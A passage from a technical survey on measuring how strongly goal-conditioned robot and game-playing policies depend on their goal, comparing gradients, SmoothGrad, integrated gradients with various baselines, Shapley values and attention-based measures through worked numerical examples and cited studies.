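| cube-double | 40% | 47% | 37% | 57% |
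| cube-triple | 4% | 5% | 4% | 30% |
| scene | 63% | 69% | 62% | 74% |
| antmaze-giant | 73% | 72% | 74% | 87% |

Which parts of the state the policy responds to seems to matter more than how strongly it responds overall. On cube-triple, the penalties weakened the policy's dependence on the state but recovered almost none of the gain from matching the teacher. The same was true in an easier test, where the arm had to move only one cube and ignore the other two. SAW succeeded 18% of the time in that test, the $\ell_1$ penalty raised this to 24%, and matching the teacher raised it to 74%.

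When Zhou and colleagues gave teacher and student the same architecture, success on cube-triple stayed at 30%, so a benefit passed on from the original teacher's smaller, simpler network doesn't explain the gains with cubes. It may explain part of the gain in the large maze, where success fell from 87% to 80%.

Zhou and colleagues got mixed results when they added the same idea to RIS, an algorithm whose subgoals come from a learned generator. The success rate rose from 21% to 47% in one large maze for a humanoid robot, but stayed at 3% on cube-triple and fell from 81% to 59% on cube-single. They suggest that a poor subgoal can force the student to match noisy derivatives. If so, the method helps only when the teacher's derivatives are good.

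A sharper test of whether goal sensitivity increases success would keep the state-Jacobian term and add a penalty that holds the goal Jacobian at its old level. If success still rose, the greater goal sensitivity would be a by-product. If the gain disappeared, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger, although the penalty might also reduce success in other ways.

The causal question also depends on what "goal sensitivity" means. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) defines it behaviourally, as how much better a policy achieves a goal when aiming for it than when aiming for another one. By this definition, high sensitivity is nearly the same as success, and the paper shows that a policy maximises it exactly when it is optimal. A large goal Jacobian doesn't guarantee that a policy is optimal, because the Jacobian can also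 be large for a policy that moves the wrong way.

### Saturation

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current goal. Take a policy with one goal number and one state number:

$$a = \tanh(5g) + 0.1\,s$$

The function $\tanh$ rises steeply from $-1$ to $+1$ around zero and is nearly flat elsewhere. At $g = s = 1$ the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial g} = 5\left(1 - \tanh^2 5\right) \approx 0.0009, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = 0.1$$

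The goal share is $0.0009 / 0.1009$, or about 1%. Yet changing $g$ from 1 to $-1$ changes the action from 1.1 to $-0.9$, which reverses the movement, while the same change to $s$ only reduces the action from 1.1 to 0.9. For the same policy at $g = 0$, the goal derivative is 5 and the share is 98%.

A goal input is saturated when it has a large effect on the action overall but almost none locally. If moving the goal from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change the action, a derivative near zero is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats saturation as a mismatch between the method and the question. Fisher information can miss the overall effect too, because it also measures sensitivity to small changes in the goal. Integrated gradients can recover the goal's contribution if the integration path crosses the region where the action changes steeply.

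Saturation is common in at least one real network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to normal brightness and recorded an image classifier's score for its chosen label. The score levelled off for every image, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness. The raw scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

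Sundararajan and colleagues also show that the remaining gradients can be misleading. The network gave a photograph of a camera a score of 0.994 for the right label, but most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose to 0.997.

They hypothesize that gradients saturate only after a network has learned a feature well. If the same holds for goals, a policy's goal Jacobian could shrink during training because the policy has become very good at telling its goals apart. Saturation could therefore explain the low goal shares that Zhou and colleagues measured. The results with the oracle planner count against this explanation, since the policies trained on more distant goals also did worse at reaching nearby subgoals. Without such behavioural evidence, a low goal share could mean either that the policy ignores its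 goal or that its response to the goal has saturated.

### Goals with nothing in between

Many goals are discrete, such as a task number or an instruction in words. One can still differentiate with respect to the number or the word vectors, but a small step leads to an input that doesn't correspond to any goal. For example, there is no task 0.01, and the points between the vectors for "bowl" and "plate" are generally not words.

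The derivative can then be wrong in either direction. Suppose the only valid goals are $g = 0$ and $g = 1$, and consider two policies:

$$a = 3g^2 - 2g^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \sin(2\pi g)$$

The policy on the left outputs 0 for one goal and 1 for the other, so it distinguishes them perfectly, but its derivative is zero at both. The policy on the right outputs 0 whichever of the two goals it is given, but its derivative is $2\pi$ at both. Training does not directly constrain a network's output between valid goals, so either pattern could occur.

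Such gradients can still be informative in practice. Dong and colleagues used gradients with respect to instruction tokens to identify steps where language mattered. The gain on the discrete puzzle also shows that derivatives can be useful in training when the true rule has sharp boundaries. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the teacher network, which approximates the boundaries smoothly. But neither result shows what the size of a token gradient means. When there are few valid goals, directly comparing the actions for two of them avoids this problem.

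### Noise, and what game-playing agents showed

Researchers found another weakness of gradients when they applied them to agents that play video games. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) published an early example of this use in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a method others had developed for image classifiers. Their agent for the driving game Enduro had separate streams for the value of a situation and the relative advantage of each action. They computed the Jacobian of each stream with respect to the screen and overlaid it on the image. The value stream was sensitive to the road, the horizon and the score, while the advantage stream responded mainly when a car was immediately ahead, which is when the choice of action matters.

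Later results were less encouraging. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six kinds of saliency map on agents for Breakout and for Seaquest, a submarine game. They judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging because noise mixed with the important features. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave the clearest and steadiest maps. It helped them find two wiring errors in an agent that was still scoring well.

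They also tried Grad-CAM and a variant of it, which produce a separate map for each possible action. They expected a map to highlight, for example, the fish that the submarine was swimming away from, but they found no sign of this in any of the agents. The maps showed what the network had detected, but not which feature had driven the choice. A network may likewise register its goal clearly and still not act on it.

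*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for the noise. When they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, the classifier's answer stayed correct, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Training shapes a network's outputs but does little to make its derivatives vary smoothly. Sarpong and Commey describe the extreme case as white noise and note that the effect grows with a network's depth.

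The remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients. Applied to the goal, it becomes

$$\hat{J}_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_g(s,\, g + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad found that, for images, noise of 10–20% of the input's range worked well and that averaging more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. The maps were judged by eye, so the evidence is more about how clear they look than how faithfully they reflect the model.

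The result can depend heavily on how much noise is added. Suppose goals in the $\tanh$ policy range from $-1$ to 1. Noise of 10% of that range raises the average goal derivative at $g = 1$ from 0.0009 to about 0.0065, which gives a goal share of 6%. Noise of 20% raises it to about 0.14, which gives a share of 58%, because some of the noisy goals land on the steep part of the curve. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a trade-off between locality and stability. If goals are words or task numbers, the noisy copies are not valid goals.

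Removing noise from a goal share requires averaging the Jacobians over the noisy copies before taking norms. If a derivative flips between $+1$ and $-1$ over tiny distances, its signed values average about 0, but its absolute values average 1. Averaging norms over many state-goal pairs makes the estimate less variable but does not remove the noise's contribution. SmoothGrad also cannot fix other faults in the method it smooths. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad inherits that method's response to changes in how the input is represented, such as a shift of the origin.

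More recent work on game-playing agents relies less on inspecting attribution maps by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the attribution within each object or input channel, such as vision or joint position. Treating the goal as another channel would give its share of the total attribution. They measure these totals throughout training on the same set of inputs, so any change must come from the network's weights, and they repeat their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and other methods. They also run behavioural tests, such as changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout, because they hold that attribution alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature.

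## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline goal

Integrated gradients can cope with saturation because it averages gradients along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of the $i$-th input number as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

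Here $F$ is the single number to explain, such as one dimension of the mean action. The actual input $x$ contains both the observation and the goal, and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The scores always add up to the difference in output between the two ends, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

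Take the saturated policy $a = \tanh(5g) + 0.1\,s$ at $g = s = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. The two inputs act separately, so each one's score is the change it causes by itself:

$$\mathrm{IG}_g = \tanh 5 - \tanh 0 \approx 1.0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_s = 0.1$$

The goal share is $1.0 / 1.1$, or about 91%, compared with about 1% for the plain gradient. The path starts at $g = 0$, so it crosses the region where the action changes steeply.

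Suppose the baseline has $g' = 1$ and $s' = 0$. The factor $g - g'$ is then zero, so the goal's share of the attribution drops to 0%. With $g' = -1$ and $s' = 0$, the share is 95%. All three cases use the same policy and input and differ only in the baseline.

### Checking the number of steps

A program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

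Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They recommend checking that the scores add up to about $F(x) - F(x')$, and using more steps if they don't.

In the $\tanh$ example, ten steps give the goal a score of 0.75 instead of 1.0, so the scores add up to 0.85 instead of 1.10. Fifty steps give a total of 1.05, which is just within 5% of the correct value. The totals are too low because the sum leaves out the starting point, where the gradient is largest. Including both endpoints at half weight (the trapezoidal rule) gives the correct total to three decimal places with the same ten intervals.

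Published step counts vary widely. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8 steps on a vision-language model, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) used 500 on an image classifier. A few steps can be enough if the gap in the completeness check is small, so the gap is worth reporting along with the step count. But completeness holds for every baseline, so the check can't show whether the baseline was sensible, and the shares of 91%, 0% and 95% would all pass it.

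### Baselines for a goal channel

| Baseline goal | What the goal's score measures | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The effect of the goal's numbers, counted from zero | Zero may be a real goal, or unlike any input in training |
| Average goal | The effect of departing from the average goal | The average may not be a possible goal |
| Empty instruction | The effect of having an instruction at all | The policy may never have trained without one |
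| Padding tokens | The effect of the words, with the prompt's layout unchanged | The policy may never have had to read padding |
| Another valid goal | The effect of requesting this goal instead of that one | The result depends on the alternative |

Zero is the usual baseline, but Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it is ambiguous, since a real input can also be zero. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, the blood sugar level gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk. Goal positions have the same problem. Suppose a gripper's velocity is $0.8\,(g - s)$, the gripper is at $s = 1$ and the goal is at the origin. The velocity is $-0.8$, and a zero baseline credits all of it to the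 gripper's position, although any other goal would have produced a different velocity.

Using the average goal as the baseline often gives a very different score from using zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes such differences to what is being measured, since each score is relative to its own reference value. Suppose the action is $a = 0.5\,g$, where $g$ is the distance to the goal, and all goals lie between 1.9 and 2.1 metres away, with an average of 2 metres. A goal at 2.1 metres scores 1.05 against zero but only 0.05 against the average. Most of the first score comes from what all the goals have in common, so the second better measures how much the particular goal matters.

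The average goal can also be unlike any actual goal. If half the goals are in a bin on the left and half in a bin on the right, the average is on the table between them, where the policy has never had to put anything. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that attributions become unreliable when the baseline is far from the data, because the distance between baseline and input then dominates the scores.

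A policy can react strongly to an empty instruction, the seemingly natural way to represent having no goal, without being very sensitive to what the instruction says. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's Long tasks. For each layer, they used gradients to estimate how much the altered instruction affected the models' error in predicting the demonstrated movements. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction, and even more strongly to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left". Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about the same as that of replacing a noun with a synonym.

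An empty baseline could therefore give the instruction a large score even when the policy's actions depend little on which object the instruction names. The evidence is better for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5, because the gradient estimates agreed closely with actual interventions only for GR00T N1.7. An absent object isn't a valid goal either, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond if the instruction named a different object on the table.

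Using padding tokens as the baseline keeps the prompt's length and layout the same. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaced only the user's words with padding, left the template and special tokens in place, and used a black image as the visual baseline. Its scores therefore exclude the effect of the template. But models normally learn to skip padding, so their response to a padding baseline may be arbitrary.

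*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that removing an input gives a meaningful result only if the model has trained on inputs with that part missing. Its language models therefore train on partly masked text. An engineer could do the same for a policy by hiding the goal in some of the training examples. The policy would then learn what to do when the goal is hidden, and comparing its behaviour with and without the goal would have a clear meaning. This doesn't help with policies already trained the usual way.

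### Another valid goal as the baseline

Using another valid goal as the baseline avoids having to represent the absence of a goal. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) similarly used a counterfactual image from another class as the baseline for image classifiers. For a robot told to put the bowl on the stove, the baseline could be the same camera image with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate.

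When only the goal differs, completeness gives the goal's total score without any integration:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{goal}} \mathrm{IG}_i = F(s, g) - F(s, g')$$

Running the policy once with the actual goal and once with the baseline goal, then subtracting the outputs, gives the same total as integrated gradients. Because only the goal changes, its share of the difference is 100% whenever the outputs differ, so the size of the difference is the useful figure. Integrated gradients only adds a way to divide that difference among the parts of the goal, such as the words of an instruction.

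That division depends heavily on the alternative. Between "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate", only the last word changes, so "stove" gets all the credit and "bowl" gets none, even if the policy relies on "bowl" to decide what to pick up. Measuring the effect of "bowl" requires an alternative that names another object. If that object's name has more tokens than "bowl", the words after it shift to later positions, and the method compares unrelated words that share a position.

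Two recent methods instead look for a baseline at which the model's output does not favour any single class. Morasso and colleagues search for an input on the boundary between two classes. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose a reference output, normally one that gives every class the same probability, and change the input step by step until the model's output is close to it. They note that the reference could also favour a chosen alternative class. For a policy with discrete actions, this would mean looking for a goal input at which the policy does not favour any single action. But that input may not be a goal anyone could state, and if the goal has no effect on the policy's output, changing it will not make the action probabilities more even. The tests so far used synthetic data and image classifiers.

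### Inputs that are no instruction at all

The path between any two instructions passes through blends of their word vectors, which generally don't correspond to any words. A path from a zero vector also starts at a point that isn't valid text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that zero is a natural limit of unimportance because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

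Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline can give very misleading results in a language model. On a prompt where a plain gradient had identified "Columbia" as the main reason the model predicted "liberal", integrated gradients gave disproportionate credit to the earliest words. At the start of the path, where all the vectors were close to zero, the gradients were large and almost entirely on the first few positions. Liu and colleagues link this to the attention sink, a tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to early positions regardless of their content. Further along the path, words such as "and" often scored highest. The method also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

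This is one worked example, but a similar effect could distort a goal share by inflating the share of whichever input the policy reads first, the image tokens or the instruction.

Blended inputs distort the attribution less when the observation stays fixed. The goal's total then depends only on the two ends of the path, which can both be real instructions, and the blends affect only how that total is divided among the words. For the same reason, the method works for the two policies with valid goals at 0 and 1, where the plain gradient was misleading. Moving from 0 to 1 correctly gives the goal a score of 1 under $3g^2 - 2g^3$ and 0 under $\sin(2\pi g)$. If the observation changes along with the goal, blended inputs can change how the total is divided between the two, and so the goal share.

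### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one alternative goal, a researcher can draw many from a distribution $D$ and average the results. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a version called expected gradients, which draws a new baseline and a new point on the path for each sample. With the observation held fixed, it becomes

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(g) = \mathbb{E}_{g' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(g_i - g'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(s,\; g' + \alpha(g - g')\big)}{\partial g_i}\right]$$

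These scores add up to $F(s,g) - \mathbb{E}_{g'}[F(s,g')]$, the difference between the action for this goal and the average action over goals in $D$.

That total can be zero even when the action depends strongly on the goal. Suppose a robot steers at $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ when told to go left, straight on or right, and $D$ contains the three goals equally often. If the robot is told to go straight on, the differences from the three baselines are $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, which average to zero. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives two thirds.

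The choice of $D$ matters too. Goals drawn from the whole training set will include instructions to open a drawer when the scene has none, so some of the measured effect will come from mismatched inputs. A better choice is the set of goals possible in the current scene, such as the ten tasks that share a scene in LIBERO's Goal suite.

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it needs more samples. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients approached completeness more slowly than integrated gradients with a single baseline. They also compared baselines by removing the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 images and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did well. A blurred image did well too, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the results partly depended on whether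 the baseline and the test represented missing information in the same way. They did not conclude which baseline was best.

Martino and Tschiatschek review later proposals, which include weighting candidate baselines by how suitable they are. For goals, the weights could reflect how often people make each request in that scene, so the average would describe normal use of the robot.

### When the goal determines how the scene matters

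In the $\tanh$ policy, the goal and the state each added their own part to the action. Real goals usually change what the policy does with the observation. Suppose an object is at position $s$, and the goal is $g = 1$ for "approach it" or $g = -1$ for "avoid it". The policy $a = g\,s$ then moves the robot in the right direction. With a zero baseline,

$$\mathrm{IG}_g = g\int_0^1 \alpha s\,d\alpha = \frac{gs}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_s = s\int_0^1 \alpha g\,d\alpha = \frac{gs}{2}$$

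Each input gets half the credit. But if the observation stays fixed and the baseline is the opposite goal, the action changes from $-gs$ to $gs$ and the goal gets all the credit. If the goal stays fixed and the baseline has the object on the opposite side, the observation gets all of it. Removing either input would stop all movement, so a goal share of 50% here doesn't mean that the goal is half as important as it could be.

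The equal split comes from changing both inputs at the same rate. If the goal moved from 0 to its final value first, the action would stay at zero until the observation changed, and the observation would get all the credit. Reversing the order would give all the credit to the goal. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because, among methods that integrate along a single path, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. They acknowledge that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

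Other reasonable rules can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs could change, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. If an agent's speed were the lower of the highest safe speed in a scene, $x_1$, and the speed a person had requested, $x_2$, the request would get no credit under integrated gradients and half under Shapley values.

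With only two channels, the Shapley calculation is simple. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, define a version that replaces missing inputs with their baseline values. Applied to a goal and an observation, it gives the goal

$$\phi_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(s,g) - F(s,g')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(s',g) - F(s',g')\big]$$

This method takes four runs of the policy and no gradients, and it never blends two instructions. But it pairs each goal with both observations, and some of those pairs may make no sense.

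The choice of baseline can even give credit to an object that has no influence on the current action. Return to the gripper with a can at $-1$ and a milk carton at $+1$, and suppose it now follows its goal perfectly:

$$a = g\,x_{\text{milk}} + (1 - g)\,x_{\text{can}}$$

When asked for the milk ($g = 1$), the agent moves at $+1$, and moving the can would not change this. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the goal $+1$, the milk's position $+0.5$ and the can's position $-0.5$. The can gets a score because $g = 0$ is the request for the can, so the can's position affects the action along most of the path. The goal's share is 100% with signed scores and 50% with absolute ones. If the baseline instead keeps the objects in place and changes only the goal, to the can, the goal gets $+2$, the full change from moving left to moving right.

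### Instruction tokens and generated actions

When the goal is an instruction in words, the inputs are the numbers in each token's vector, and the goal's total is the sum of their signed scores. Researchers often compute the scores at a hidden layer instead, which amounts to treating that layer as the input and the rest of the network as $F$, as *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows. An early layer is safer for measuring the goal's share, because in later layers the image positions may already contain information from the instruction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used the first transformer block.

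A policy that generates its actions as tokens may change its action partway along the path. Makowski and colleagues kept the originally generated sequence fixed and computed its log-probability along a path from corrupted token vectors to the original ones. For a policy like π0.5, $F$ is instead a number computed from the final movement, with the starting noise held fixed.

Researchers can also compute integrated gradients separately for each output token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for an English-to-German translation system, using a baseline with zero vectors for every input token except the start and end markers. The method attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps to approximate the integral because the network was so nonlinear. For OpenVLA, separate scores could show that an instruction affects the arm's sideways movement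 but not its grip. If the scores are computed on log-probabilities, adding them gives the scores for the whole action. But if the baseline keeps the real earlier action tokens, those tokens may already reveal the arm's direction, and the method will attribute little of the remaining movement to the instruction.

With log-probability as the output and the observation fixed, the goal's total is

$$\log \pi(a \mid s, g) - \log \pi(a \mid s, g')$$

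If the instruction raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.1 to 0.9, the total is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. When the goal is hidden from a policy that has learned to act without one, its action probabilities may equal their average over the goals that occur in that scene. In that case, the goal's total, averaged over those goals and the actions the policy takes for them, is the mutual information between goal and action given the scene. Lian and colleagues showed that this quantity is close to zero when each scene has only one task.

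### An early use on a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to an agent trained on CoinRun, a version of the coin game that Langosco and colleagues used. They explained the agent's value estimate, its prediction of success, in terms of a hidden layer that detected objects. They used a baseline of zero for the whole layer and ten integration steps.

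Coins generally received positive scores, and enemies and buzzsaws negative ones. The scores also helped explain the network's errors. At one point, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues then tested their interpretation of the network by editing its weights to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the agent's failures from hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature affected the agent's actions as well as its predictions. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels by hitting one, so the network must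 also have had other ways to detect them.

Some scores had unexpected signs, such as positive scores for parts of a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a network could add 1% to its prediction for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and get much the same result. The same correlation makes a positive score for the coin limited evidence about the goal of an agent like the one Langosco and colleagues studied, which generally ignored the coin after they moved it.

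## Attention weights on goal tokens

A transformer policy computes attention weights every time it acts, so a researcher can record how much its action positions attend to the goal tokens without computing any gradients. These weights are easy to average into a goal share, but they omit much of what determines a token's effect on the action.

### Attention in one head

At each layer, every position $i$ holds a vector $x_i$. A head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for each position. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

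$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query and $m$ runs over the positions that $i$ may read. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

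The matrices $W^V$ and $W^O$ and the vector $b^V$ are also learned. A residual connection adds the outputs of all the layer's heads to the vector already at position $i$.

### From weights to a goal share

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, describe a full procedure for policies built on OpenVLA's architecture, whose input consists of image tokens, then text, then action tokens:

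1. Run the policy on recorded inputs, save the weights of every head in every layer, and drop the markers at the beginning and end of the sequence.
2. Keep only the rows for the action tokens.
3. In each row, add up the weights on each group of tokens, such as the image or the instruction.
4. Average over action tokens, heads and samples.
5. Rescale the totals in each layer so that the groups add up to 1.

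For one sample and layer $\ell$, with $H$ heads, action positions $Q$ and goal tokens $G$, steps 3 and 4 give

$$\frac{1}{H\,|Q|} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in G} A^{\ell h}_{ij}$$

Which rows of the attention matrix are relevant depends on how the policy produces its actions. A model that generates actions token by token predicts each token at the position before it, so the first action token is predicted at the last prompt position. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the relevant rows belong to the action positions, and their weights change at every denoising step. Jiang and colleagues ran π0.5 with ten denoising steps and 18 layers, so each chunk of actions had 180 sets of attention weights, with several heads in each. The action positions start as random noise, so their attention may differ between the first and last steps, and averaging over steps would hide any difference.

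Averaging attention over heads can hide a head that specialises in the goal. If one head out of eight puts 0.8 of its weight on the goal and the others put none, the average is 0.1, the same as if all eight put 0.1 on it. The goal's share of attention also needs to be compared with the share it would get if attention were perfectly even. With 500 image tokens and 20 instruction tokens, the instruction would get $20/520$, or about 4%.

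### Large weights on tokens that contribute little

A head multiplies each weight by the vector $f(x_j)$, which can be tiny. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a goal token whose vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 on an image token whose vector has length 2.0. Their contributions have lengths

$$0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03, \qquad 0.1 \times 2.0 = 0.2$$

The goal token has 86% of the two tokens' combined weight but only 13% of their combined contribution.

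Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens, full stops and commas received very large weights but generally contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

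A likely reason is that the weights in a row must add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to collect. The head can add almost nothing by putting most of the weight on a token with a short vector. Earlier work on BERT found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected its predictions, which fits this explanation.

This could make a goal share too high or too low. If the full stop after an instruction collects attention in this way, counting it as part of the goal will inflate the share. If a marker outside the instruction collects most of the attention, the instruction's share will be small even when the instruction contributes much of the head's output. Removing known markers helps, but a researcher may not know which other tokens collect attention in the same way.

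### Weighting by the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone. They tested this on a German-to-English translation system, and the lengths recovered the word pairs that people had marked as corresponding more accurately than the weights did. This is good evidence that the lengths better show where a head gets its information, though it doesn't show what the whole network does with that information.

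Jiang and colleagues adapted the measure to robot policies. For action position $i$ and source token $j$, they add up the contributions over all layers and heads, then take the length:

$$e_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} A^{\ell h}_{ij}\, v^{\ell h}_j W^{O,\ell h}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert_2}{\sum_{m} \lVert e_{im} \rVert_2}$$

Here $v_j$ is the token's value vector before the output matrix $W^O$. The instruction's share is the sum of $s_{ij}$ over the instruction tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that this share was smaller than that of the dominant visual or robot-state inputs.

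The score sums the contribution vectors across layers before taking the length, so contributions from different layers can cancel. If a goal token adds $(1, 0)$ to the action position in one layer and $(-1, 0)$ in a later one, its score is zero, even though the first contribution may have changed what the layers in between computed. Adding the lengths instead would give 2, but would also count contributions that really cancel.

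A contribution can also be long without affecting the action. If the policy's movement depends only on the first coordinate, a goal token that adds $(0, 2)$ in the final layer has a large score but no effect. A contribution can be large but nearly the same for every goal, too. Comparing $e_{ij}$ for two different goals in the same scene would reveal this.

A subtler problem is that the formula takes the weights $A_{ij}$ as given, although the goal may have determined them. A transformer could use two layers to implement the earlier policy that goes to the milk or the can as requested. In the first, the action position reads the goal token. In the second, it uses that information to form a query that matches the requested object, and reads the object's position from the image. Nearly all of the movement then comes from an image token, so the goal can get a small share even though it determined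 which object the arm approached.

### Goal content that arrives through other tokens

After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. An image token that has attended to the instruction can pass some of the instruction's content on to the action, and the usual calculation attributes this to the image. Likewise, an instruction token that has attended to the image can pass on visual content.

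The token order and the attention mask determine which of these can happen. In a causal model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the images come first, as in OpenVLA, the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, but the instruction tokens can take in a lot of information from the image. Attention to the instruction may then overstate the goal's role. With bidirectional attention, information can mix in both directions.

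Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the original inputs. They average the weights over heads to get $\bar{A}^\ell$, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection, and multiply the results:

$$\hat{A}^\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

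The entry $R_{ij}$ is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path that could have carried information from input $j$ to position $i$, then adding up the products.

Take a two-layer policy with one goal token, one image token and one action position. In the first layer, the image token puts 0.8 of its attention on the goal and 0.2 on itself. The action position reads only the image token in both layers, so its raw attention to the goal is zero. After mixing in the identity, the image token's first-layer row is 0.4 goal and 0.6 image. The action position's row is 0.5 image and 0.5 action in each layer. Its rollout score for the goal is

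$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.2$$

Rollout therefore gives the goal 20%, all of it by way of the image token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed when they replaced each one with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention did nearly as well in the first layer (0.69), before information from different words had mixed. But on a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, no attention measure had an average correlation above 0.14 with gradients, so rollout's advantage doesn't hold for every model and comparison.

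Rollout still uses raw weights, so a token that collects attention and contributes little gets full credit. It also assumes that the residual connection and the heads contribute equally, and it leaves out the rest of each layer's computation. Three other limits matter for policies:

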